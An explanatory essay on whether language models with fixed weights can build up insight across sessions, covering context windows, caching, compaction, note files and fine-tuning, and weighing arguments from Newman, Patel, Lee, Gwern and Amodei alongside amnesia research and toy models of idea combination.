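# Can language models accumulate insight without long-term memory?

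## What a language model keeps when a session ends

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Apart from some random sampling, its output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it is given or has already produced in the session. A session is one continuous run, such as a conversation or a job, and it ends when the text that built up during it is gone. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so each session starts with the same model.

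This matters mainly because companies now sell models as agents, not just to answer one-off questions. An agent is a model inside a harness, which is software that lets it open files, run commands and take notes. It may work on one project for days. People disagree about whether what it finds out can add up over many sessions to the kind of insight a person reaches after years in a field, given that the model itself does not change. They disagree partly because the word "memory" covers several quite different arrangements.

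In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant that works on a large body of code for a week. On Friday it tries a fix that crashes the build, the process that turns source code into a working program. On Monday, with no memory of this, it tries the same fix again. It needed to remember only that the fix does not work in this code, which could have been stored in any of five places.

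### The context window

On Friday afternoon the lesson is in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take into account at once. The harness ran the build, the build failed, and the harness automatically added the error message to the conversation. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, each new request includes the whole earlier conversation as well as the new message, so the model processes the error message again every time it responds. Instructions, tool results, images and the response in progress also take up room in the window.

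For the rest of Friday, then, the agent will probably not suggest that fix. This is in-context learning, in which something in the model's context changes its behaviour while its weights stay the same. It can work from a single example and takes effect on the next response, but it disappears completely when the context is removed.

Anthropic's recent models have context windows of up to a million tokens, compared with 200,000 for its older ones. In *Context engineering*, a guide published by Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) built a research agent that reads eight review documents on the biology of ageing, each about 41,000 tokens long. Together they come to roughly 329,000 tokens, which is too many for the smaller window and fills about a third of the larger one.

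Filling the window costs money, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall also get worse as the token count grows, an effect that engineers call context rot. Du adds that models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material near either end. A crash report followed by half a million tokens of later work may still be in the window but have no effect on what the agent does.

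### The cache

The second place is the provider's store of key-value states, which is easy to mistake for a separate memory. These states are intermediate results that the model calculates for each token and uses to refer back to earlier tokens as it processes new ones. Recalculating them for the whole conversation at every request would waste a lot of computing, so providers save the states for the opening stretch of a prompt and can reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. According to OpenAI's documentation, any change to the earlier text prevents reuse from that point onward.

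These saved states are short-lived. OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes by default on its newer models, or at least 12 hours for a higher fee. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes after each use by default, or for an hour at extra cost (*Prompt caching*). Caching saves money when requests share the same opening. On most of OpenAI's newer models, writing to the cache for the default period costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading from it costs a tenth of the ordinary price. Processing the same opening in ten requests therefore costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing it once, compared with ten times without a cache.

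The cache affects speed and cost. It holds no information about Friday's crash beyond what is in the conversation text, because the same weights can recompute the same states from that text. It also doesn't free any space in the context window. If the cache expires over the weekend but the harness has kept the conversation, the only loss is the extra money spent processing the text again on Monday. If the conversation is gone, a leftover cache entry is useless, because a request must include the matching text to use it.

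### Compaction

A long job will eventually fill even a large context window. The usual solution is compaction, which replaces older context with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a scheme in which the model writes the summary itself, either when the application asks for one or when the conversation reaches a set length. The most recent turns can stay word for word. OpenAI has a version that returns an encrypted item instead of a readable summary, so developers cannot check what it kept.

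Friday's lesson survives compaction only if the summary includes it in enough detail for the agent to use. A summary such as "Tried several fixes, build still failing" would be accurate but wouldn't keep the agent from repeating the mistake. Isabella He calls the process "lossy by design" and points out that an overly aggressive summary can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later.

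Repeated rounds make this worse. Du works through a case of an agent with 50 exchanges a day, whose harness summarises as it goes. After a week the record of 350 exchanges has passed through at least three rounds of summary. An instruction from the first day, such as never to call the production database directly, may survive one round and is just the sort of rare but important detail that tends to vanish by the third. This is an illustration and not a measurement, though Du says that it resembles faults people have reported in working assistants. Anthropic evidently expects something like it as well: its overview|

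Developers can write their own summarising instructions when the default summary omits something needed in a later turn.

Compaction requires an extra pass over the conversation and invalidates the cache because it changes the opening text. The summary lasts until the next compaction condenses it or the session ends, when it disappears along with everything else in the context window.

### Notes outside the model

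For a lesson to be available in a later session, it has to be stored outside the context window. External memory means notes, files or databases outside the model that it can write to and read back into its context. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model issues requests to create, read, edit or delete files in a directory, and the developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. The model has standing instructions to check the directory before doing anything else, with a warning that its context "might be reset at any moment".

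Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is close to Du's imagined assistant. Each session starts with a fresh context window. The harness then loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. These notes can include build commands and "debugging insights". If one of the loaded lines records that the fix crashed the build, Monday's session starts with that lesson. But the model does not write a note every session. It saves what seems likely to be useful later, so a lesson that looks unimportant at the time can be lost.

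A bigger store creates a different problem because the harness has to search it instead of loading everything. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The useful record is the crash log from two sessions ago, but a search for similar wording may well return something else, and the agent then behaves as if it had never written the log.

Notes last until somebody deletes them, and they take up little storage. The larger drawbacks arise when a model reads them. Notes take up room in the context window, and old ones can mislead. For example, a note that a certain fix fails may become false once someone repairs the underlying fault in the code. Du observes that a false note like this can persist because an agent that always avoids an action never collects the evidence that would correct the note.

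A memory store, however large, affects the model only through the context window. Du sets this out in two equations. In the first, the agent's action at step *t* comes from applying the model, with weights *θ*, to the current input, the current goals and whatever the agent reads from its memory *M* at that step. The second updates *M* based on what just happened. *M* changes from one step to the next, but *θ* has no time index, so the weights stay the same however many notes the agent stores.

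### The weights

Training sets *θ*. A training program gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction with what came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Fine-tuning trains a working model further, on a much smaller scale, usually with examples selected for a purpose.

To get Friday's lesson into the weights, an engineer would have to assemble examples (the error, the bad fix, a better one), train the model on them, check the result and deploy the new version. The agent would then not need to look the lesson up, and it would take no room in the context window. The lesson would last as long as that version of the model, unless later training overwrote it.

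In-context learning and fine-tuning can both produce an agent that avoids the bad fix. In-context learning changes what the model reads, so clearing the text undoes it. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to everything it reads, including text unrelated to the build, which makes its effects harder to limit to the intended behavior.

Du gives three practical reasons not to fine-tune a model after every session: each update requires a training run, it is hard to find where in the weights a particular fact is stored, and methods for removing a fact afterwards are still immature. For these reasons, most agents in service rely on stores that people can inspect. A provider also typically serves many customers from one set of weights, so a lesson from one firm's code would either reach every customer or require a separate version of the model for that firm. Training on new material can also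 damage a network's existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Learning that happens during use and lasts, by whatever mechanism, is called continual learning.

### Keeping a lesson and building on it

Here, "without long-term memory" describes a model whose weights do not change with use. Whether a folder of notes counts as long-term memory is partly a matter of definition. Under either definition, the main question is whether a model with fixed weights, helped by whatever text its harness brings back, can reach insights that build on its own earlier ones.

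Retention means that something learned in one session is still available in a later one. Compounding means that the agent uses something it learned earlier to make a gain it could not have made otherwise. Compounding requires retention, but an agent can retain what it learned for years without any compounding.

An office assistant might keep notes on its user. In January it records that she writes dates with the day first, and in March that she takes no meetings on Fridays. By December it has two hundred such notes and applies every one correctly, but it solves no harder problems than it did in January. The notes don't build on one another, so deleting the one about dates would not affect how well the one about Fridays works.

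Remembering a fact also differs from gaining a new way of understanding a field. A fact such as "that fix crashes the build" fits on one line. An engineer who has worked with the same code for a year can often anticipate trouble from a change nobody has tried. She could write down some of the knowledge she uses, but the rest may be implicit knowledge, which a person or a model can use but cannot put into words. The parties to the dispute disagree about how much of expertise is implicit knowledge and whether notes can substitute for that knowledge.

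Memory tests measure different abilities. Du reports that models with very high scores on LoCoMo, a benchmark that includes questions about conversations spread over as many as 35 sessions, do far worse on MemoryArena, where later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. Evidently, a model can recall information well without using it well. MemoryArena comes closer to testing whether insights compound, but its tasks depend on one another by design, whereas a researcher has to discover which early findings will be useful later.

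A test for accumulation has to check whether an agent with a history can do things the same agent can't do without it, and whether its later gains depend on its earlier ones. Researchers could check the first by giving two copies of the same model, in the same harness, the same new problem and the same generous amount of time, but giving only one of them the history. The history may be in notes or, for a model that has trained on its own experience, in the weights. They could check the second by removing early lessons from the history and seeing whether the later gains still appear.

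The office assistant passes the comparison trivially, since a fresh copy cannot know about Fridays, but it fails on dependence. The debugging agent could pass both tests. Suppose Friday's crash leads it to discover, the following week, that two parts of the program write to the same file, and a month later this discovery lets it redesign the program to eliminate a whole family of faults. The agent's insight has compounded if a fresh copy with the same allowance cannot find the redesign and the agent cannot find it without the earlier discoveries. If the fresh copy finds the redesign in an afternoon, the agent's notes only saved some time.

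## The argument that large insights grow from remembered small ones

The debugging agent's redesign took a month and depended on two earlier discoveries. Several writers think that most large insights come about in this way, and that a model whose weights stay fixed therefore cannot have them. None of them sets the argument out in steps, but their essays have roughly this in common:

1. People reach a large insight by way of many smaller findings and hunches, which they collect over weeks or years.
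2. They cannot tell at the time which of these will matter, so they have to keep them until something later makes them useful.
3. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one session to the next except what its harness saves as text.
4. Saved text is not enough, either because much of what matters is implicit knowledge or because the right piece does not come back at the right moment.
5. So a model with fixed weights cannot reach an insight that takes more than one session to build.

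The premise that models keep only text describes how providers run them today. The claims about people can be tested, and psychologists have done some of the testing. Most of the disagreement is about whether text is enough for insight to accumulate, and the writers who think it isn't have different reasons. The conclusion doesn't rule out insights that a model can reach within a single session, and a session can hold more now than when the first of these essays appeared.

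### A short explanation for many facts

Steve Newman, a programmer who writes about AI, made an early version of this argument in 2023. He describes an insight as a short explanation that covers many separate facts, as natural selection does for living things. His business example is DocSend, which sells a service for sharing documents securely. Its co-founder told him that the founders saw a power imbalance in emailing documents, because the sender loses control of the document and can't tell whether the recipient has opened it or passed it on. They designed the product to correct that imbalance. Newman compares them with a team that interviews the same customers, tallies the complaints and builds the ten most popular features. That team has the same facts but will probably build an incoherent product.

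Newman thinks people arrive at ideas like this after spending anywhere from weeks to a lifetime gathering material and throwing out bad explanations. His essay on memory from the same year, Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, explains this process by describing thinking as a loop in which a person picks out some information, works on it to get a new thought, and repeats. Picking out the right information is often the hard part, which is why so many ideas look obvious afterwards.

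Newman illustrates the argument with a broken cable box. A technician is coming tomorrow afternoon, and the householder remembers that the last one had trouble parking, so he asks his wife to take the car to work and free the space. The memory came up by itself, through a chain of associations from repair to driving to parking, and nobody would have thought to search for it. Newman doubts that a database that searches by similarity of meaning would return the parking trouble rather than, say, the last technician's name.

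Another of his examples comes from a Microsoft researcher, who showed a language model an online shop's monthly sales. Sales were flat from October to February except for a rise in December. The researcher mentioned that the shop had run an advertisement early that month and asked whether it explained the rise. The model answered that it probably did, overlooking that shops generally sell more in December.

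This example supports the part of Newman's argument about retrieval but weakens the part about storage. The fact about December almost certainly appeared many times in the model's training data, so it was already stored in the weights. A larger or more lasting store would not have helped, because the model failed to recall a fact it already had.

Some of Newman's technical complaints are out of date. He wrote that models could not edit or delete what they had stored, but current harnesses let them do both. His point about scale holds up better. He estimates that picking a handful of useful facts out of a few million is a thousand times harder than picking them out of a few thousand. Training a model to do this is also difficult, because when a novel takes two years to write, a choice at the start about what to remember may prove useful only at the end.

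Newman also recorded a case he wasn't sure counted as an insight. An acquaintance in nuclear astrophysics had failed to find a faster way to solve a certain class of equations. GPT-4 suggested writing candidate methods as trees of arithmetic operations and using a genetic algorithm to search them, an approach the acquaintance believed nobody had published. The suggestion combined two known techniques, which a model can do in one session if both are in its weights. The argument from accumulation applies mainly to insights that give a short explanation for many new observations, because somebody has to collect the observations first.

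### The saxophone pupils

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, is more concerned with skill. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of children who get one attempt each. When a child makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes notes on what went wrong for the next child, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel thinks no child will ever play well this way, however good the notes become.

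Patel's argument came from his own frustration with using language models. He guessed that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with them to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. When he drafted an essay with a model passage by passage, its first four paragraphs or so were bad and he rewrote them himself. Its suggestions then became good, but the model lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that he gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research.

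In June Patel had called the lack of continual learning "the fundamental problem", but by December he seemed to see it more as the next in a series of problems. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* still treats learning on the job as what makes human workers valuable. A biologist had told him that part of her work was judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a separate training program for every such task in every laboratory. But he now expected continual learning to arrive in stages. AI companies would probably release an early form in 2026, and reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also expected that by 2030 they would have made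 a lot of progress on it but still not have automated all knowledge work, because other gaps would have appeared.

In August 2026, Patel restated the saxophone case in stronger terms. He argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that even an infinite line of students, each leaving notes for the next, could never produce a text that would let a beginner play well on the first try. He had also changed his mind about what would happen once models learn from use. In December he had expected diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant would see little that the others had missed, and he thought rivals would soon copy any breakthrough. In August he predicted that a company with the best model would pull further ahead, because more people would use it and it would learn more from them.

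The thought experiment is convincing about saxophones, but it is harder to say how far it applies to language models. The children have never touched the instrument, whereas a language model has trained on an enormous amount of other people's work before its first session. Playing also depends on control of breath and fingers that nobody can fully describe. Patel's example of drafting essays is closer to the work that models do, but in it the model relearned his taste within a few paragraphs. Repeating this every session is expensive and annoying, and it may well rule a model out as an employee. But a model that can't do a whole job well might still make a discovery.

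### Hunches and handovers

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers technology and economics, replaces the untrained children with competent adults in *I don't think we are close to “AI scientists”* (2026). He imagines an employer who gets a different temporary worker from an agency each week. Each worker knows the profession and spends several hours at the end of the week writing well-organised notes that the next one can search. Lee thinks this would work for a receptionist, a pharmacist or a plumber, but would fail in jobs where a new person needs months to become useful. When he was an intern at Google in 2010, he needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to an internal database.

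Lee concedes that the comparison is unfair to models in one respect. A model reads a 100,000-word document in seconds, so it can leave far longer notes and go through hundreds of handovers in the time people need for one. He accepts that agents may make progress on fairly hard problems this way, but he bases his argument on what the notes leave out.

Lee gave ChatGPT part of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012 about a theft of maple syrup, to show that models have implicit knowledge. After five paragraphs, ChatGPT was unsure who wrote it. After four more, it named Lee with some confidence but could not point to anything in the text that identified him. Lee argues that people add to their implicit knowledge all day. His own best ideas start as hunches that he believes well before he can defend them, and he may have to think about them for days before he can write them down. When an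 agent hands over to a new session, it passes on only its files, so any hunch it could not put into words is lost.

That last step is true more or less by definition. The claim that original insights come from such hunches is more doubtful, and Lee acknowledges that it is itself "a strong hunch". It rests on one experienced writer's account of his own mind. Many scientists would probably recognise the description, but it is hard to test.

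The argument also has a gap, because a hunch lost at a handover may be recoverable. ChatGPT formed its view about the maple syrup essay from nine paragraphs, and a fresh copy that read the same nine would probably form it too. If the harness keeps the original records, a later session can form the same hunch by reading them. It can't recover hunches that rest on more material than one session can take in, or on things that nobody recorded. This loss is smaller than the loss of all implicit knowledge, but it may well include what Lee has learned in more than twenty years of reporting.

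### Slow discoveries

Darwin's theory of natural selection is the usual example of an insight that took years, and historians can follow its development closely in his notebooks. He returned from the *Beagle* voyage in October 1836 and opened his first notebook on the transmutation of species the following July. Over the next fourteen months he took notes on fossils, island animals and domestic breeds, and wrote down theories that he later dropped. In late September 1838 he read an essay in which Malthus argued that human population tends to outrun the food supply, and saw that a struggle to survive would preserve some variations and destroy others. He published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

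Many people had read Malthus without arriving at natural selection, so Darwin's earlier material does seem to have made the difference. But much of that material was on paper. He obviously remembered a lot too, and we can't tell from the notebooks how far he would have got with only his notes or only his memory. Alfred Russel Wallace, who found the same theory independently, is a better example of insight drawn from memory. By his own later account, the idea came to him in 1858, during a bout of fever in the Malay Archipelago, when he happened to think of Malthus, whom he had read about twelve years before.

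Two famous cases can't establish that large insights always grow slowly. People remember the discoveries that make good stories, and nobody has a list of the insights that came quickly.

Examples from ordinary expertise show that remembered context saves time, but they don't show that insight compounds. Newman compares a colleague who has been at the company for ten years with a new employee whose career is just as long. The new employee needs far more explanation and time for the same task, entirely because she lacks the colleague's memory of the company. Lee similarly spent weeks reading at Google before adding his column. Both still completed their tasks.

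### What amnesia does to invention

A more direct test would be to look at people who cannot form lasting memories. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern starts with them in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), which takes up Patel's question of why language models that know so much had apparently never produced a major breakthrough. That premise was reasonable in mid-2025 but is now disputed. One possible answer is that a network with frozen weights has something like anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories. Gwern knows of nobody in history with that condition who produced a major novelty.

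The lack of major discoveries by people with severe amnesia is, on its own, weak evidence that discovery depends on memory, because both severe amnesia and major discoveries are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people in the history of modern science have had severe amnesia, and that one person in 100,000 makes a major discovery. Even if amnesia did not impair invention, the expected number of discoverers among them would be only 0.1. Amnesia also interrupts careers, and the brain damage that causes it often impairs older memories or other abilities.

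The nearest thing to a counterexample is a woman known as LSJ, a professional illustrator who had drawn covers for the *New Yorker*. *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia* (Gregory, McCloskey and Landau, 2014) describes her case in detail. In 2007, when she was 57, encephalitis destroyed almost all of her hippocampus, the part of the brain on which new memories of facts and events depend. She scored 34 out of 36 when copying a complicated figure, but zero when she tried to draw it from memory ten minutes later. Yet she still makes new art that is "recognizably hers". Many of the later drawings combine pictures with word puzzles, which her earlier work did not. She also sight-reads unfamiliar viola music and improvises in its style.

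LSJ's drawings show that a person can make new things, and even a somewhat new kind of thing, without forming new memories of events. Nobody claims that the drawings are a major novelty, and they rely on skills from a long career. LSJ's position is rather like that of a model with fixed weights, which can produce a great deal from what it learned in training.

Duff, Kurczek and colleagues (2013), in *Hippocampal amnesia disrupts creative thinking*, gave the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking to five patients with hippocampal damage and IQs in the normal range, and to ten healthy people of similar age and education. The tests include tasks such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object and building a picture around a few given lines. Rubin, a co-author, also reported the study in her doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Neuroscience Methodologies Provide Insight into Medial Temporal Lobe Contributions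 to Perception* (2013). According to the thesis, the patients averaged 57.0 on the verbal part and 74.6 on the drawing part, against 101.7 and 101.8 for the healthy group. One patient thought of two uses for cardboard boxes, while the matched healthy participant thought of 26, including a suit of armour. Given an oval to build on, a healthy participant drew a giant tick that carried paying passengers over a city, and a patient turned it into an egg and drew a chicken above it.

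This result supports Gwern's argument less than it first appears to, because the instructions and materials stayed in view throughout and each task lasted only five to ten minutes, so nobody had to remember anything from an earlier occasion. Duff and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus helps people combine ideas in the moment, in addition to storing them. If so, people with amnesia may invent less because the damage impairs this combining, whatever its effect on accumulation. Freezing a model's weights leaves its ability to combine ideas within a session unchanged.

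Other studies of such patients disagree with one another. Warren, Kurczek and Duff (2016), in *What relates newspaper, definite, and clothing?*, reported deficits on problems where several clues point to one answer, like the one in the title (the answer is "article"). Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients to work out how events might have gone differently. The patients could take a situation apart and recombine its elements, and apart from a subtle difference they did about as well as healthy people. Age at injury may also matter. Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011), in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, note that people whose damage dates from very early in life have generally been able to imagine events normally, whereas people who became amnesic as adults have had trouble. I would not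 put much weight on any single result, because some groups had as few as five people and two of Duff's patients had damage beyond the hippocampus.

Amnesia can also impair memory for events while sparing the ability to learn skills. The best-known patient, H.M., could form almost no new memories of everyday events after surgeons removed tissue from both sides of his brain to stop his epilepsy, but his ability to learn skills still tested as normal. Rubin describes this as the general pattern, and LSJ fits it too. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* reports that she practised unfamiliar viola pieces and was tested on the same day and again 14 days later.

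A person with amnesia can improve at an instrument without remembering the lessons, but Patel's relay of children cannot. A language model with a folder of notes is in nearly the opposite position to the person with amnesia, because it has a record of the lessons but no benefit from the practice. Gwern's comparison with amnesia and Patel's saxophone example concern different abilities, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

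### Combining stored ideas

Gwern suspects that models lack something besides memory. People keep thinking when they have no task, and ideas sometimes come to them about things they haven't considered for years, whereas models run only when somebody prompts them. He sketches a possible remedy, which he calls a "day-dreaming loop". A program draws two items at random from a store of facts and ideas and prompts a model to look for a connection between them that isn't obvious. It then prompts a model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. If the score is high enough, the program adds the result to the store, where later rounds can draw it.

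The loop is expensive because almost all pairs lead nowhere. Gwern estimates, as a rough upper bound, that it would multiply the cost of using a model by twenty, which few customers would pay for an occasional surprise. The loop can run with fixed weights, though his comparison with amnesia might suggest otherwise, as long as somebody keeps the database outside the model that serves as the store in his sketch. Training the model on the results is optional.

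Gwern thinks such a search can keep producing insights after it has found the easy combinations, based on an economic model from Jones (2021). *Recipes and Economic Growth* starts from the old observation that new ideas are often combinations of existing ones. In the model, trying an idea is like drawing a number at random from a probability distribution, and progress depends on the highest number so far. If very high numbers are extremely rare, each new record takes many more draws than the last. Earlier theory got steady growth by assuming a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. Jones showed that this assumption is unnecessary if the number of draws grows as fast as the number of possible combinations.

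Suppose, as a simple case, that each recipe's score is a random draw and that the chance of a draw exceeding *x* is *e*^(−*x*). Among *K* draws, the expected number above *x* is *K* × *e*^(−*x*), which falls to one when *x* = ln *K*, so the best draw is usually near ln *K*. *N* ingredients can be selected in 2^*N* ways, each a possible recipe, so the best recipe scores about *N* × ln 2. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and a best score of about 6.9, while twenty give just over a million recipes and a best score of about 13.9. Doubling the ingredients doubles the best score, so if the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, the best score does too.

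This assumes that somebody tries every recipe, whereas Gwern's loop tries only pairs. Ten ingredients make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the ingredients raises the best score only from about 3.8 to 5.2 in the same simple case. Gwern's loop gets beyond pairs by storing the results. A useful pair, once stored, counts as a single item, so pairing it with something else gives a combination of three. The loop would still miss a combination of three ideas if no two of them looked interesting together, though Gwern thinks such combinations may be too rare to worry about.

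The role of memory can be illustrated with a toy model in which an agent pairs each new idea with *n* stored ones, and each pair has a probability *p* of producing another useful idea. Each new idea then leads to *np* others on average. With *n* = 100 and *p* = 1/1,000, that average is 0.1, so a hundred new ideas lead to about ten more, those ten lead to about one, and the process soon stops. With *n* = 2,000 and the same *p*, each idea leads to an average of two others, which lead to four and then eight. The threshold is *n* = 1,000, where each idea leads to one other on average. Above that threshold, a line of ideas can still die out by chance, and when the average is two, about one in five does.

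A language model's weights already hold a vast number of facts, so it could pass the turning point in its first session. If each idea led to two others and the session had time for five rounds, one idea would lead to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 more. But if nobody saves these ideas, the next session starts from the beginning. Poor notes could have much the same effect. If a handover in every round lost six out of ten new ideas, each idea would lead to an average of 0.8 others instead of 2, and the growth would stop.

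Compounding in this model requires memory, but a large memory does not guarantee it. The office assistant could add thousands of notes about dates and meetings without raising its chances of a useful combination, because *p* for such notes is close to zero. Retrieval can also fail, as Newman's examples suggest. An agent that stores 2,000 ideas but looks at only a random 100 of them is back to 0.1.

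The critic in Gwern's loop also has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every useful pair but also one useless pair in a hundred. Out of 2,000 pairs, it would accept the two good ideas and about twenty bad ones, and the program would add all of them to the store as material for the next round.

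## The view that written notes and long contexts are enough

Gwern's loop can build up ideas while the weights stay fixed. Several people in the AI industry similarly think that an agent learning on the job can do most of what a person does by remembering if it reads everything relevant to its work, writes down what it finds out and rereads its notes later. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, makes the boldest version of this claim. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as writing that if companies keep scaling their systems, "we'll get something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

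The case is stronger when its defenders concede that a model gets less from reading than a person gets from practice, but argue that it can make up for this by reading much more. A model can read in about a minute what would take a person weeks, and can reread it at the start of every session. Companies also release better models every few months, and each new model can read the notes the last one left.

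### Learning by reading

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made part of this case on the Big Technology Podcast (2025). Asked about Patel's complaint that a model is stuck with the abilities it has on release, he replied that models do learn within the context window, much as a listener takes in a conversation, and that "there's no reason we can't make the context length 100 million words today". He said this was roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, and that it would fill many of the gaps but not all of them. He also thought that models would transform the economy even if they could not keep learning after release. He argued that a Nobel laureate who could never read another textbook would be at a disadvantage, but that ten million such laureates would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology.

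In a February 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought that in-context learning and the broad knowledge from training might be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure. He said that lengthening the context is an engineering problem. A company has to train the model on longer texts and then find enough fast memory to hold the key-value states while the model runs. He added that Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, and that this work had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

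Patel asked when a model could match a video editor who had spent six months learning his taste. Amodei answered that the model would watch the earlier interviews, read what people had written about them, go through the history of edits and question the staff. In effect, it would reconstruct the six months from records. He gave about even odds that this would be possible within one to three years.

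They also disagreed about programming. Amodei said that customers of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel suspected that this was because a codebase is already a written memory of the work, which few other jobs have. Amodei thought this supported his view, because the model can learn by reading what a new engineer takes six months to learn.

They may both be right. Reading can replace months of experience when the work leaves a nearly complete record, as programming does. A video editor's files contain the cuts but usually not the reasons for them. An employer could record more of the reasons, which might help the agent more than a larger context window would.

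### What a file-based agent writes and reads

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has described agents that work this way, like OpenClaw, a framework released in late 2025 for running agents on a user's own computer. Such an agent consists of a language model, a Unix shell (a program for running commands), a file system, notes in a simple text format, and a timer that wakes the agent at intervals. Lee quotes Andreessen's conclusion: "At the end of the day, your agent is just its files." If the user replaces the language model, the agent's personality changes somewhat but its memories stay. The agent can also rewrite its own files, and Andreessen was especially impressed that it can add new functions to itself on request.

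Insight accumulates more easily if lessons carry over when a company replaces its model. When a company trains a lesson into one model's weights, it generally has to train the lesson again into the next model. A lesson in a file carries over without retraining, and a better model may get more use out of it.

Claude Code shows the procedure in detail. Suppose a programmer uses it on the same project on Monday and Tuesday.

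1. On Monday the harness opens a fresh context window and loads two kinds of text. One consists of instruction files named CLAUDE.md, which people write. The organisation's file comes first, then the user's own and then the project's. The other is MEMORY.md, the model's index to its notes from earlier sessions.
2. More instructions load as the work requires them. If the agent opens a file in a subfolder that has its own CLAUDE.md, the harness adds those instructions too.
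3. The programmer tells the agent to install packages with a tool called pnpm, not npm. The model judges whether this would help in later sessions and, if so, writes a note to disk. According to *How Claude Code Memory Works*, a software vendor's guide, it puts detailed notes in topic files, such as one on debugging, and keeps the index short.
4. The session ends, but the notes remain in a folder tied to the project.
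5. On Tuesday the harness loads the index again. If a build fails, the model can open the debugging file. It does so with ordinary file tools and not with a search by similarity of meaning, as Vectorize's *Claude Code Memory* explains.

The last step depends heavily on file names and index entries. If Monday's lesson is saved in a file called "miscellaneous", the model is unlikely to open it on Tuesday.

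The index is also small. Its 25-kilobyte limit is about 6,000 tokens at four characters each, or 0.6 per cent of a million-token window. The window has room for many more notes, but Anthropic recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably.

Other coding agents have similar files. Anthropic's documentation explains how to bring in rules written for Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf, along with AGENTS.md, a file that several agents share.

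Chat assistants keep notes too. In August 2026 Anthropic joined the memory of its Claude chatbot to that of Cowork, its agent for office tasks. If a user explains in chat how her team defines its metrics, Cowork can apply the definition when it prepares a quarterly review. Digital Trends' *Claude now remembers what you told it, wherever you use it* reports that the memory now updates during a conversation instead of afterwards, and that users can read, edit or delete the memory files, which are sorted by topic. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports that the feature is on by default for free and paid individual accounts.

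Most of what these features store resembles the office assistant's notes on dates and meetings. Anthropic suggests using Claude Code's automatic notes for preferences, corrections and project facts that aren't clear from the code. The same files could hold a chain of research findings, but the release of these features is mainly evidence that models can use notes to retain information.

### A year of work in tokens

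Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how many tokens it would take to record what a person reads and thinks at work. It assumes that the person reads 30,000 tokens a day, or about three scientific papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech. At 125 words a minute, the thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch rounds the daily total of 90,000 tokens up to 100,000, or about 35 million a year.

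That figure includes weekends. At 90,000 tokens a day for 230 working days, the total is closer to 21 million. Either way, a million-token window holds ten or eleven days of work. Amodei's 100 million words are about 133 million tokens, which would last a little under four years at Epoch's rate. This is much shorter than the lifetime he estimated because Epoch counts reading and silent thought, while he counted only what a person hears.

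Images fill a context window far faster than text. If an agent records its screen twice a second at 250 tokens an image, it uses 500 tokens a second and fills a million-token window in 33 minutes. Epoch calculates that ten billion tokens would cover eight months, assuming the agent records day and night. If it recorded only during eight-hour working days, they would last nearly three years.

Epoch wrote in 2025 that context windows had been growing thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a million-token window would reach 30 million a year later, enough for most of a year's work. This hasn't happened in the products people use. Lee wrote in 2026 that the limit for leading models had stayed at around a million tokens for a couple of years. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take about two million, and Epoch reports that Google chose not to release a ten-million-token version because it cost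 too much to run. Cost is evidently an obstacle to longer context windows, though Amodei may be right that there is no fundamental one.

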